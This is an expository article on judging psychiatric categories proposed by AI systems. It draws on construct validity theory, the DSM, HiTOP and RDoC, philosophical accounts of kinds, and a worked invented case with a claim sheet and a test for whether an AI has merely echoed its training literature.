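# Checking psychiatric categories proposed by AI

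## Psychiatric categories, construct validity and the missing ground truth

Psychiatric classification sorts mental disorders into named categories, such as major depression, schizophrenia or panic disorder. Clinicians use these categories to choose treatments, and researchers use them to decide who can enter a study. Committees of psychiatrists have defined the categories for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now propose their own, based on patient data, the wording of questionnaires or the research literature.

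When an AI proposes new psychiatric categories, somebody has to judge whether they improve on the existing ones. Psychiatry lacks ground truth, a set of known right answers to check them against. No blood test or brain scan can show whether a person has major depression, so none can show whether "major depression" is a good category.

### What a diagnostic category is

In the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association publishes, a category is for the most part a rule for counting symptoms. Major depression has nine: low mood, loss of interest or pleasure, a change in appetite or weight, disturbed sleep, agitation or slowness, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, poor concentration, and thoughts of death or suicide. A patient qualifies with five or more, provided that low mood or loss of interest is among them. (The manual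 adds conditions on duration, impairment and other possible causes, which do not affect the arithmetic.)

A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. Two patients can therefore share the diagnosis but few symptoms. One might have low mood, poor appetite, insomnia, agitation and fatigue, while the other has loss of interest, fatigue, guilt, poor concentration and suicidal thoughts. They share only fatigue. In total, 227 combinations of the nine symptoms qualify. If alternatives within a single criterion are counted separately, such as sleeping too little and sleeping too much, the total rises to 16,400, according to *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems*. The paper gives a figure of 636,120 for posttraumatic stress disorder.

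*Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* cites a count of 1,030 different symptom profiles among 3,703 people with the diagnosis, or 3.6 people per profile. The most common profile covered only 1.8% of them. *Understanding symptom profiles of depression with the PHQ-9 in a community sample*, which used a nine-item questionnaire, found less variety. Eight profiles accounted for 55.6% of the people who scored above the usual cut-off, and a quarter of those people reported all nine symptoms. The results differ partly because of how symptoms were counted and people were selected. The first count must have split symptoms more finely than the nine diagnostic criteria do, since nine symptoms allow only 227 profiles, and the second study selected people by questionnaire score instead of by diagnosis.

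Still, patients with the same diagnosis differ enough to explain why researchers keep trying to redefine the categories. A different set of categories might better predict who will recover, and on which treatment.

### Three existing systems

The DSM, whose current edition is DSM-5-TR (2022), sorts patients into categories by signs and symptoms that a clinician can observe or ask about. This strategy goes back to 1970, when the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed grouping patients by what is visible first and looking for the underlying disease afterwards. Expert committees judge each category by "validators", lines of evidence such as whether the condition runs in families, how it develops over time and how it responds to treatment (Zautra, 2024, *Psychiatry's New Validity Crisis*). They also weigh practical matters, including whether clinicians need the category and whether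 it could do harm.

The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), first published in 2017, groups symptoms by how they occur together in large sets of test and questionnaire answers. Researchers use factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding a small number of unobserved dimensions that could explain the correlations among many observed items. Symptoms of depression and generalized anxiety tend to rise and fall together, so HiTOP places both under a broad "internalizing" dimension, with narrower dimensions below it and a general factor of psychopathology at the top. A patient receives a profile of scores instead of a single label. *Reconstructing Psychopathology* (2025) regrouped the symptoms of DSM-5 by their co-occurrence, and the broad levels of the result resembled HiTOP's. Some of the DSM disorders mapped onto the new structure were coherent syndromes, while others were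 notably mixed.

The Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) are a research framework from the US National Institute of Mental Health. Researchers using it start from basic functions, such as the response to threat or working memory, and study how variation in those functions relates to illness. Zhao, Gu and Fang (2026), in *Brain AI Scientist*, describe the approach as dimensional and covering both behavioral and biological systems. RDoC favors evidence about causes and mechanisms. It does not supply diagnoses that a clinician could write in a patient's notes.

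An AI proposal could resemble any of these systems. Zautra argues that each has its own standard of validity, so evidence that convinces one system's supporters may not convince another's.

### Construct validity

Clinicians infer depression from what patients say and do because they cannot observe it directly, the way they can observe a rash. Psychologists call such a property a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the standard account of how to test claims about constructs. It defines a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate in people and assume shows in their test performance. A construct may come in degrees, like cheerfulness, or be present or absent, like amnesia. The paper is about psychological tests, but its argument also applies to diagnostic categories because it covers attributes that a person either has or lacks.

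The central idea of "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the "nomological network", the system of laws in which a construct occurs. Some of these laws connect the construct to things one can observe, and others connect it to other constructs. On this view, explaining what anxiety is means stating what follows from being anxious, and a construct must have some link to observation to be used in science.

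Cronbach and Meehl described a hypothetical test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If X is used only to predict sweating, that figure needs no interpretation. A claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because other explanations are possible. X might, for example, measure academic ambition, since ambitious students dread failure. In the example, X also correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Patients with an anxiety diagnosis score highest, followed by patients with depression, people without a disorder and psychopathic patients. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes the ambition explanation hard to defend. Together, though not individually, these results make it reasonable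 to interpret X as a measure of anxiety proneness, as long as the theory of anxiety predicts both the correlations that appeared and the absence of the ones that did not.

When a prediction fails, the data alone do not show why. If a researcher expects people who score high on an anxiety questionnaire to sweat more before an exam, and they do not, Cronbach and Meehl listed three possible explanations: the questionnaire may measure something other than anxiety, the theory linking anxiety to sweating may be wrong, or the study may have tested the theory poorly, for instance because the exam worried nobody. A researcher who trusts the questionnaire may revise the theory by splitting anxiety into two types, only one of which makes people sweat. That revision also changes the construct, because the network gives the word "anxiety" its meaning. Cronbach and Meehl therefore required new data to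 test any theory altered in this way. Otherwise, a researcher could save any construct by changing the theory after each failed prediction.

Construct validity comes in degrees, and researchers can often put rough limits on it. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test of creativity, defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, then at least 16% of its reliable variance (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that calls for creative thinking, a tentative lower limit for the creative share is 36%. The true share would then seem to lie between 36% and 84%. Cronbach and Meehl thought that researchers could rarely get a definite figure and could hope only for upper and lower limits, which further studies would improve.

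*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) defines construct validity as the accumulated evidence for a particular interpretation of scores, and sorts that evidence by source: the content of the items, the mental processes behind the answers, the internal structure of the answers, their relations to other variables, and the consequences of using the scores. Because the evidence supports a particular interpretation, the same 40 answers from the same patient might be good evidence of how distressed that patient is but poor evidence of which disorder he or she has.

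Reliability and clinical utility are easy to confuse with validity. A diagnosis is reliable to the degree that two clinicians who see the same patient independently would choose the same category. A category can be perfectly reliable and have no validity, as with star signs, which any two people can agree on if they know the patient's date of birth. Clinical utility is how much a category helps clinicians predict the course of an illness or plan its treatment. A category can be useful without corresponding to one specific disease. Fever, for example, has dozens of causes, but doctors still find the concept useful.

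### Why there is no answer to check

Mathematics is quite different, because a program can check a proof line by line. Each step must follow by fixed rules from what comes before, and if every step passes, the theorem follows from its axioms. The check is equally good whoever wrote the proof, even if an AI found it by a process that no one understands.

A reviewer can check parts of a psychiatric proposal, such as whether the system counted the patients correctly and whether its code produces the same groups when someone else runs it. Yet a proposal could pass every such check and still divide patients in a meaningless way. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, about the claim that a measure captures a construct, that the construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

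Existing diagnoses are a poor substitute for the missing ground truth. A proposal to replace them can hardly be justified by its agreement with them, and one that agreed perfectly would be pointless. The existing diagnoses are also not a secure standard. *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* (Phillips, Frances and colleagues, 2012) reports that virtually everyone in a long debate over the DSM accepted that most diagnoses in the then-current edition failed the usual validators, though the participants disagreed sharply about whether to change the manual.

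An experienced clinician's judgment is another candidate for the standard. Cronbach and Meehl described a psychiatrist who rates a patient as compulsively rigid. Asked why, the psychiatrist explains that the patient seemed easygoing but leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A psychologist measures rigidity by whether patients count the dots in a figure they have to copy. Neither has a better claim to be the standard, because each has taken only a small sample of the behavior in question.

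Biological research has not yet found clear boundaries between psychiatric disorders, though it may one day. *Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders* (2025) describes high genetic overlap between disorders. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, which psychiatrists have long tried to keep apart, share most of their genetic signal. Some questions about psychiatric categories may not be biological at all. The American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from the DSM after a vote of its members in 1973, and Phillips and colleagues treat that vote as an acknowledgment that scientific evidence would not settle the matter.

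An imperfect standard can still help produce a better one that replaces it. Cronbach and Meehl's best illustration is the thermometer. People first judged temperature by touch, which is very fallible, and they took the mercury column seriously because it roughly agreed with touch. They then found that observers agreed more about the mercury than about how hot a thing felt, and that physical regularities, such as the melting point of a substance, were clearer when measured with it. Later, a theory of moving particles explained why mercury expands. By then no one would have corrected a thermometer by touch. A new psychiatric category could in principle displace the DSM in the same way, by making more of the surrounding facts fit together, though this takes many studies and usually many years.

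Checking a category also requires some agreement about what it is meant to be. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that if one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another also includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test works will convince the first that it does not.

### Three routes to an AI proposal

The oldest way for AI to propose psychiatric categories is clustering. An algorithm receives measurements on many patients, such as symptom scores, brain recordings or genetic data, and groups similar patients without being given the right groups in advance. *Brain rhythm patterns point to five subtypes of depression* (Setionago, 2026) reports on a study that divided people with depression into five groups by how their brain regions coordinate electrical rhythms. Each group had its own mix of symptoms.

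A second method needs no patients at the outset. A language model turns the wording of each questionnaire item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, so that items with similar meanings lie close together. Researchers can then group the items by distance and treat the groups as candidate dimensions or disorders. *Do societal concepts and experiences of psychopathology align?* applied this method to items covering 71 dimensions of psychopathology, also had ChatGPT group the items, and compared the results with the answers of 780 people.

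The newest approach gives most of the work to an agent, a system built on a language model that can carry out a long series of steps by itself. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a general-purpose agent that takes a dataset and an open-ended goal, alternates between data analysis and literature search for up to 12 hours, and then writes a scientific report. In *AUTO-PSYCH* (2026), agents ran their own online experiments on how people judge whether a series of coin flips looks random, and produced theories that fitted the new data better than theories from the literature did. Those theories predicted people's answers, so the experiments could show they were wrong, but a set of categories can't be tested this way until someone specifies what membership implies.

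The closest example of categories from such a loop concerns long COVID. In *LLM-Augmented Computational Phenotyping of Long Covid*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) had a language model search patients' records for evidence for a hypothesis and suggest other features when it found none, while people helped revise the hypothesis. The loop produced three groups among 13,511 participants: 9,544 whose symptom score stayed below the threshold for long COVID, 3,302 who crossed it and came back down, and 665 who stayed above it. Wang and colleagues supported these groups with three comparisons, all with very small p-values. Two of them used the same symptom score that defined the groups, so a difference was almost guaranteed. The third used the number of vaccine doses, which the loop had already picked out during its search. The groups may still prove useful to doctors, but these comparisons were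 very unlikely to produce evidence against them.

### An invented case and the order of the checks

In an invented case, an AI agent receives 4,000 patients' answers to 40 questions about symptoms. All the patients have a diagnosis of depression or an anxiety disorder. The agent analyzes the answers, reads the literature and proposes replacing the current diagnoses with three categories. Category A contains 40% of the patients (1,600 people), category B 35% (1,400) and category C 25% (1,000).

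The agent could have derived A, B and C from the patients' answers, from the wording of the 40 questions, or from what its underlying language model had learned in training, which included a great deal of text about depression and anxiety, much of it organized by DSM diagnoses. The proposal would look much the same in each case.

A reviewer can take the checks in this order, with the ones that need no new patients near the front:

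1. State what the proposal claims. "A is a distinct disease" and "A helps in choosing a treatment" call for different evidence.
2. Find out whether the agent has only repeated its training text, in which case its agreement with published work counts for little.
3. Test whether the three groups exist in the data, or whether the algorithm has cut a continuous spread of patients into three.
4. Compare explanations of why the symptoms occur together. An unobserved common cause may produce them, as a factor model assumes, or they may cause one another, as a network model assumes, in the way that insomnia can bring on fatigue.
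5. Take the categories to patients, to see whether clinicians agree on who belongs in each and whether membership predicts anything beyond the symptoms that define it.
6. Have experts review the whole case, with AI help where the material is too much or too technical for them, and with a plan for what to do when they disagree.
7. Decide whether to adopt the categories, for which uses, and what evidence would lead to withdrawing them.

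## Stating what the proposed category claims

Suppose patients in category A of the invented case recover on a certain drug more often than patients in category B, but their answers vary continuously between the two categories, with as many people in the middle as at either end. A doctor choosing a drug has good reason to use these categories, but a geneticist looking for the cause of "disease A" has little reason to think such a disease exists. Whether the proposal passes therefore depends on whether the agent claimed that the categories help predict response to the drug or that they are distinct diseases. If nobody wrote the claim down beforehand, the proposal's supporters can choose whichever claim the results favor.

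Psychiatry's vocabulary makes this easy to do. *Psychiatric Diagnosis and the Endgame of Validity* points out that the field slides between "validated", meaning supported by evidence, and "valid", meaning true or real. Robert Kendell, a leading authority on psychiatric classification, used "valid" in two ways. In a 2002 chapter that Zautra quotes, he equated a diagnosis's validity with its power to predict outcome and response to treatment. A year later, *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Kendell and Jablensky, 2003) called that power "utility" and reserved "valid" for a much stricter standard.

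### A discrete entity with natural boundaries

Kendell and Jablensky call a category valid only if it meets one of two conditions. If the category is defined by symptoms, there must be a "zone of rarity" around it, meaning few people fall between it and neighboring disorders, or between it and normal health. If it is defined by something more fundamental, such as a gene or a change in tissue, that feature must be clearly different from what doctors find in similar-looking conditions. Down's syndrome meets the second condition because people with it have an extra chromosome 21. Some have only part of the extra chromosome, or have it in only some of their cells, but they are too uncommon to make the category invalid.

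A category can meet this standard before anyone knows its cause. Pathologists could distinguish Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease from other brain diseases by its spongy brain tissue before anyone had thought of prions, the abnormal proteins that cause it. But validity in this sense is all or nothing, and few psychiatric diagnoses have it. Kendell and Jablensky accepted that psychiatrists could not yet call even schizophrenia valid. Most attempts to find zones of rarity had failed by 2003, though Kendell and Jablensky thought that researchers had mostly not done the right studies.

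If the agent claims that A is a discrete entity, a reviewer would look for a thinly populated region between A and the other two categories, which statistical tests for discrete groups can help to find. A smooth spread of patients from A to B would refute the claim, even if A ran in families. Robins and Guze took a raised rate of a disorder among patients' relatives as a strong sign of a valid entity, but Kendell and Jablensky objected that continuous variation would produce the same finding. Height, for example, runs in families but varies continuously. A reviewer should also be wary if membership in a category depends heavily on its exact definition. If dropping five of the agent's 40 questions moved 500 of the 1,600 patients in A to B, it would be hard to believe that A had a natural boundary.

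The agent's data can't fully test this claim. They include no healthy people, so they can't show a gap between A and normal health.

A category that fails the test need not be discarded. Kendell and Jablensky noted that blood pressure varies continuously from normal to dangerous, so doctors set the threshold for hypertension on practical grounds.

### An attribute that causes the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A test can meet this definition even if the attribute doesn't divide people into separate groups. Body temperature, for example, varies continuously from normal to feverish, yet it exists and changes in it cause changes in a thermometer's reading. The agent could likewise claim that the questions behind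 category A measure sensitivity to threat without claiming that sensitive people form a separate group.

Cronbach and Meehl supported the interpretation of their hypothetical anxiety test with a pattern of correlations. Borsboom and colleagues think validation should instead study how the attribute produces the scores. To test whether answers reflect sensitivity to threat, researchers might raise people's sensitivity in an experiment and see whether their answers change as predicted, or ask patients how they arrived at their answers. The claim would fail if the answers reflected something else, such as a habit of agreeing with any statement. A high correlation with an established anxiety scale would be weak support, because the same habit could raise both scores.

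*Validity and Truth* calls a test valid for attribute Y if and only if the sentence "Scores on test X measure attribute Y" is true. The paper adds that the sentence's truth depends on what "measures" means, which theories of measurement define differently. A reviewer can ask the agent to fill in X and Y. If the agent can't name Y, it isn't claiming that the test measures an attribute.

This standard is demanding, because it is hard to show that a psychological attribute exists at all. Zautra finds that none of psychiatry's main approaches has seriously addressed what would show this. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argued that a cause of differences between people need not operate within any one of them. Sensitivity to threat might explain why one patient scores higher than another, even if a treatment that lowered the first patient's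 sensitivity would not change that patient's score. Anyone who claims that the treatment would change the score has to model what happens within individual people.

### A cluster of properties with blurred edges

The philosopher Richard Boyd described biological species as "homeostatic property clusters", sets of properties that occur together because some make others more likely. *Mental Disorders as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (Fried, 2026) applies the idea to psychiatry.

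Fried compares DSM categories to the category of fish. Biologists once grouped animals largely by how they looked, and some of those groups have held up. Mammals, for example, consist of a common ancestor and all its descendants. Fish do not form such a group, since the lungfish is more closely related to cows than to many other fish. Fried thinks DSM categories have the same limitation because they too rest largely on superficial resemblance.

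Even a well-established species can't be defined as exactly as a chemical element. Every hydrogen atom has one proton, and every atom with one proton is hydrogen, but no single property belongs to all crocodiles and only crocodiles. Wolves also have sharp teeth, and a crocodile without teeth is still a crocodile. Members of a species share properties that tend to occur together for a reason. For instance, a giraffe's long neck requires an unusually powerful heart, and its grasping tongue helps it eat from trees. These tendencies have exceptions, so giraffes are similar but not identical.

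Fried then imagines measuring every animal on a few million properties and plotting each one as a point. The points would form messy clouds. Beavers would lie far from giraffes, but bonobos and chimpanzees would be much harder to separate. Some regions would be empty, such as the one for large insects, which don't exist because of the way insects breathe. Biologists have to draw in the species themselves, and they tend to get fewer when they group animals by whether they can interbreed than when they group them by ancestry.

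Mental health has the same structure, on this account. Its properties include genes, hormones, personality, life history and response to treatment as well as symptoms. One property may cause another, as when sleepless nights lead to poor concentration. Two properties may be linked through a third, as when people diagnosed with depression take antidepressants and lose their libido as a result. Trauma or poverty may cause many problems at once. Fried proposes mapping all these associations and illustrates this on a small scale with 29 characteristics of 1,193 students. The strongest dimension combined depression, anxiety, stress and similar problems. Another combined lifetime trauma with low socioeconomic status and worries about money, and a third combined alcohol use with extraversion and a large social network.

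Fried concludes that people have to impose diagnoses on such a map because they can't discover them there, and that there is more than one scientifically sound way to do so. Having a goal helps them choose. Clinicians want categories that point to a treatment, insurers need to decide who gets coverage, and courts need to determine criminal responsibility. Fried therefore recommends developing several classifications for different purposes instead of searching for one that serves everybody.

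If Fried is right, patients with the same diagnosis should differ from one another, disorders should overlap, and treatments should work across diagnoses. Psychiatrists find all three. But an agent could give a reviewer the same argument to excuse almost any defect in A, B and C as expected blurring.

The fish example only partly shows what makes a category wrong. Most fish have gills and fins and live in water, and those properties go together for good reasons, so fish look like a legitimate property cluster. The category serves cooks and fishery inspectors well but fails for someone who wants groups that reflect descent. If goals decide between classifications, as Fried argues, then "fish" is a mistake only relative to a goal, and a reviewer can't call A a mistake in that sense until the agent has stated its goal.

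Some failures would count against a cluster whatever the goal. The properties that define A might not occur together in a second set of patients, or they might occur together only because several items on the questionnaire are the same question in different words. Fried also warns against using a label as an explanation. Belonging to category A does not explain why a patient sleeps badly, just as being a giraffe does not explain why an animal has a long neck.

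An agent can make a bolder claim by naming the mechanism that holds the cluster together. Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2011), in *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?*, compared several views of what a disorder is. *The essentialism of early modern psychiatric nosology* explains that they rejected essences because the causes of mental disorders are too varied and messy. They did find "mechanistic property clusters" a useful idea. Tsou (2016), in *Natural kinds, psychiatric classification and the history of the DSM*, goes further and argues that stable biological mechanisms make some disorders, including schizophrenia and depression, natural classes. If so, there are classes to discover. The high genetic overlap between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder is a difficulty for this view, though disorders can share genes without sharing a mechanism. An experiment could contradict an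 agent's claim about a mechanism by changing the mechanism and leaving the symptoms as they were, a risk that Fried's version avoids.

### A practical kind chosen for a purpose

Peter Zachar, a philosopher of psychiatry, calls mental disorders "practical kinds". Psychiatric Times describes these as stable patterns that people can identify and classify in light of their scientific goals and interests. In *Les troubles psychiatriques et le modèle des espèces pratiques*, Zachar draws on philosophers who deny that even chemical elements have real essences, and argues that because the world is so complex, many different decisions can legitimately shape the definition of a disorder. But in *The Practical Kinds Model as a Pragmatist Theory of Classification*, Zachar (2002) wanted to recognize several valuable ways of classifying the world without accepting "whatever-goes relativism".

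An agent that presents A, B and C as practical kinds has to say what the categories are for, who would use them and what alternative they should outperform, but it does not have to explain why the symptoms go together. It might claim, for example, that psychiatrists who know a patient's category choose an effective first treatment more often than those who know only the DSM diagnosis and overall symptom severity. A trial that found no difference would refute this. The result would apply only to that use, because usefulness varies with the setting. Kendell and Jablensky point out that a diagnosis of bipolar disorder may be very useful on an acute admission ward but less so in a rehabilitation program, where staff may care more about which residents take their medication.

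A category can also look useful for a trivial reason. According to Kendell and Jablensky, the DSM-IV definition of schizophrenia predicted outcome well largely because it required the illness to have already lasted some time. If an agent used the length of past illness to form category C, finding that patients in C stay ill for longer would be weak evidence that C is useful.

*Are Mental Disorders Natural Kinds?* (2014) criticizes the practical-kinds model, allowing that Zachar's thesis may be right but finding considerable defects in the arguments for it. Zachar reports another complaint, that fitting every disorder into a single model is not pluralistic enough. The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguishes several kinds, including natural, discrete, fuzzy and practical ones, and *Clusters, lines and webs* notes that he finds different disorders that exemplify each. The agent may therefore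 need to make a separate claim for each category, since A could have a sharp boundary even if B and C shade into each other.

*How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about natural kinds* includes practical, political and ethical aims among those that a scientific category can serve, and warns that the aims behind a single category may conflict. For example, a broad category might help more patients get the care they need but be useless for a drug trial.

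### Different standards of validity

An agent that has stated its claim must also say whose standard of evidence it accepts. Zautra compares four such standards. The validators that the DSM's committees weigh most heavily are the course of an illness and its response to treatment. HiTOP researchers look first at how well their dimensions fit the correlations among symptoms. Network researchers want a theory that explains how symptoms cause one another and can survive testing. The Research Domain Criteria base validity on evidence that a brain circuit or other biological system carries out the function in question.

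People can therefore draw different conclusions from the same fact. Researchers have found few biological markers for DSM diagnoses. Defenders of the manual reply that its categories still predict what happens to patients, while Thomas Insel, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, put the DSM's validity at 0%. HiTOP has been through a similar dispute. Haeffel and colleagues argued in 2021 that it was not valid because it had no theory that data could refute. DeYoung and colleagues answered that its dimensions were coherent and distinct, and could be tested by how well they fit data. Zautra thinks nobody can declare a winner, because the two sides used different standards and neither explained what it meant by validity.

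Zautra does not expect these standards to merge. HiTOP's constructs are statistical factors from test data, while those of the Research Domain Criteria are biological and cognitive functions that experts selected, so the two may not refer to the same things. Zautra proposes "interactive pluralism", in which researchers in each program would spell out their own standard and keep it while those in the other programs criticize it, without counting on a consensus. In the meantime, they would develop shared standards of utility for practical comparisons, starting with course of illness and treatment response and drawing on the philosopher Miriam Solomon's work on kinds of utility. Zautra concedes that researchers in different programs disagree about utility too, but thinks they have more room to negotiate because usefulness always depends on the setting.

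This would help support a claim that A, B and C are practical kinds, but it would not settle whether A is a discrete entity. A reviewer should also check that the evidence is the kind the claim needs. If the agent claims that A has a biological basis, it needs biological evidence. A good statistical fit to the questionnaire answers is the kind of evidence HiTOP uses and does not meet that standard.

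All of these programs rely on judgment as well as data. For example, experts decided to separate HiTOP's somatic dimension from its internalizing dimension. An AI agent working without a committee has to make such choices too.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Any method that groups patients by similarity has to decide which similarities count. Satosi Watanabe proved this in 1969. His result is called the ugly duckling theorem because it seems to imply that a duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other. In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe treated it as one case of a more general theorem.

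Suppose three patients, P, Q and R, differ from one another in some way. A predicate is anything that is either true or false of a patient, such as "sleeps badly" or "sleeps badly or is left-handed". If predicates that are true of exactly the same patients count as one, there are eight predicates, which fit nobody, P alone, Q alone, R alone, P and Q, P and R, Q and R, and all three. P and Q share two of these, the one that fits only them and the one that fits all three patients. The same is true of the other two pairs, so by this count every pair is equally similar.

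The same holds for any number of patients. Each of N patients is either on a list or off it, so there are 2^N lists. A list that includes both P and Q can include or omit each of the other N − 2 patients, so there are 2^(N−2) such lists, a quarter of the total, whichever pair one picks. Another quarter include P without Q, and another quarter include Q without P. Any two patients therefore share one third of the predicates that fit at least one of them. With the agent's 4,000 patients, if no two are exactly alike, there are 2^4000 predicates and every pair shares 2^3998 of them.

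An algorithm can find groups only because something has already given some predicates more weight than others. In the invented case, whoever wrote the questionnaire did much of this weighting, since each of the 40 questions counts and nothing else about the patients does.

Changing the weights can change the groups even if every answer stays the same. Suppose that ten of the 40 questions are about sleep and two are about panic attacks, all with yes-or-no answers. P's answers differ from Q's only on the two panic questions and from R's only on the ten sleep questions. If every question has equal weight, P differs from Q by 2 points and from R by 10, so the algorithm puts P with Q. If sleep and panic each count for one point in total, P is equally far from both. If panic counts for two points and sleep for one, the algorithm puts P with R.

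Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, shows that several attempts to exclude contrived properties, such as "sleeps badly or is left-handed", fail to solve the problem. Any two different things still share one third of their properties if we count only predicates that fit at least one actual thing, and none if we count only the most specific predicates. Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and weight them, giving an "or" property no more weight than any of its parts. Major depression is a long "or" property, because any of 227 combinations of symptoms meets the criteria. By this measure, two patients who share the diagnosis therefore have less in common than two who share one of the combinations.

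The usual reply to the theorem is that some features matter more than others. This is a good reply, and it means that groupings are not all equally good. Ancestry matters more than shape to a biologist studying how animals evolved, and response to a drug may matter more than appetite to a doctor choosing a prescription. But philosophers disagree about what makes one feature matter more than another. According to Blumson, Nelson Goodman thought it depends on what is important to us, while David Lewis thought it depends on how natural a property is, regardless of anyone's interests. Their disagreement is close to the one between someone who sees A as a practical kind and someone who sees it as a discrete entity.

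A reviewer should therefore ask the agent which features it used, how it weighted them and why, and whether it chose the weights before or after it saw the groups. The reasons have to fit the claim. Weights that favor the likely causes of an illness make sense if A is supposed to be a disease, while a claim about treatment calls for weights that favor whatever predicts recovery. The reviewer can also ask how many patients change category under other reasonable weights.

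### A claim sheet for the invented case

Suppose the reviewer asks the agent what its categories are for, and the agent answers that they should help psychiatrists choose a first treatment. Before running any test, the reviewer writes this claim on a single page, along with the results that would refute it. The thresholds below are invented, and another reviewer might choose different ones, but they must be set before anyone sees the new data.

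| Item | Entry for categories A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Replace the patients' current diagnoses with A (1,600 of the 4,000 patients), B (1,400) and C (1,000) |
| Main claim | Practical kinds: knowing the category helps a psychiatrist choose between an antidepressant and psychotherapy as the first treatment |
| Supporting claim | Property clusters: patients bunch into three groups with similar answers, though some fall in between |
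| Claims the agent does not make | That A, B and C are separate diseases, that a single attribute causes the answers in each, or that any of them has a sharp boundary with normal health |
| Users | Psychiatrists seeing adult outpatients for the first time; not courts, insurers or researchers looking for causes |
| Rule for membership | Each patient goes into the category whose average answers are closest to the patient's own |
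| Features and weights | 40 questions with equal weight, including ten on sleep and two on panic attacks; family history, length of illness and past treatment have no weight |
| Reason for the weights | None so far; the agent must give one or repeat the analysis with equal weight for each topic |
| Competitor | The DSM diagnosis together with the total symptom score |
| Evidence so far | The answers from which the agent formed the categories; nothing on treatment |
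| Evidence still needed | A trial with new patients, in which chance decides whether a psychiatrist chooses the treatment by category or by the competitor, with recovery measured after six months |
| Result that would refute the main claim | Fewer than five extra recoveries per 100 patients when psychiatrists use the categories |
| Result that would refute the supporting claim | The three groups do not reappear in new patients, or more than a quarter of patients change category when each topic has equal weight |
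| If the agent changes its claim | It fills in a new sheet, and the test starts again with new patients |

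## Checking whether the AI has only repeated its training text

Suppose the agent adds a line to its claim sheet saying that A, B and C closely resemble groups of symptoms that HiTOP researchers had already found. This resemblance may not be independent support for the categories. The agent's language model has almost certainly learned from papers about HiTOP as well as the DSM, and the categories may have come from that literature.

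The resemblance is stronger evidence that the categories are good if poor categories would be unlikely to show it. Suppose the reviewer initially gives A, B and C a 50% chance of being good categories, and expects good categories to resemble HiTOP's 90% of the time. If the agent had worked from patients' answers alone, poor categories might resemble HiTOP's only 30% of the time, and the resemblance would raise the chance that A, B and C are good from 50% to 75% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3)). If the agent tends to reproduce HiTOP whatever the patients answer, poor categories would also resemble HiTOP's 90% of the time, and the chance would stay at 50%.

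Categories that come from the literature can still be good, since the literature records a great deal of clinical observation. But the AI has added no evidence for them beyond what the literature already contains. Asking another AI to judge the categories doesn't help much if it learned from the same text.

### From the wording of questions to a taxonomy

To find out how much of a taxonomy could have come from text, researchers can build a second one from text alone. In *semanticfa*, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) present software that does this for any questionnaire. The language model they used gives each question an embedding of 4,096 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose "I lie awake at night" becomes (3, 1), "I wake up too early" becomes (2, 1), "I feel close to panic" becomes (1, 3) and "My heart races" becomes (1, 2).

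The researcher then computes how similar each pair of questions is, usually by cosine similarity. This means multiplying the two embeddings number by number, adding the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the embeddings' lengths. For the two sleep questions, this gives (3 × 2 + 1 × 1) / (√10 × √5), or 0.99. The similarity between the two panic questions is also 0.99, while no sleep question has a similarity above 0.80 with a panic question. A clustering algorithm would therefore put the sleep questions in one group and the panic questions in another before any patient had answered them.

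Researchers then compare the questions' wording with patients' answers. The agent's 40 questions form 780 pairs, and each pair has a score for how similar the wording is and a correlation between patients' answers. If the pairs with similar wording are also the pairs that patients answer alike, the similarity scores and the correlations will themselves correlate strongly.

So far this taxonomy groups only questions. To sort patients, the researcher can score each patient on each group of questions and assign them to the group on which they score highest relative to other patients. The answers then determine each patient's group but don't affect what the groups are.

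Embeddings capture meaning imperfectly and are especially poor at telling opposites apart. In an example that Yanitski and Westbury take from Hommel and Arslan, a widely used model rated "I am the life of the party" as slightly more similar to "I keep in the background" (0.35) than to "I make friends easily" (0.32). In psychiatry, the same fault could place having far too much energy, a symptom of mania, close to having none. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, adds that embeddings from modern language models also reflect things that have little to do with meaning, such as punctuation, capital letters and how common a word is.

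### How well wording predicts answers

Even so, similarity in wording predicts well which questions people will answer alike. Ravenda, Preti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs*, used a 42-question scale of depression, anxiety and stress that 39,775 people had filled in online. With the best of ten embedding models, the similarity in wording between two questions had a correlation of 0.77 with the correlation between people's answers to them. For 30 of the 42 questions, the question closest in wording also had the most closely correlated answers, compared with about one expected by guessing. An older model, BERT, reached only 0.50, so the match depends a lot on the model.

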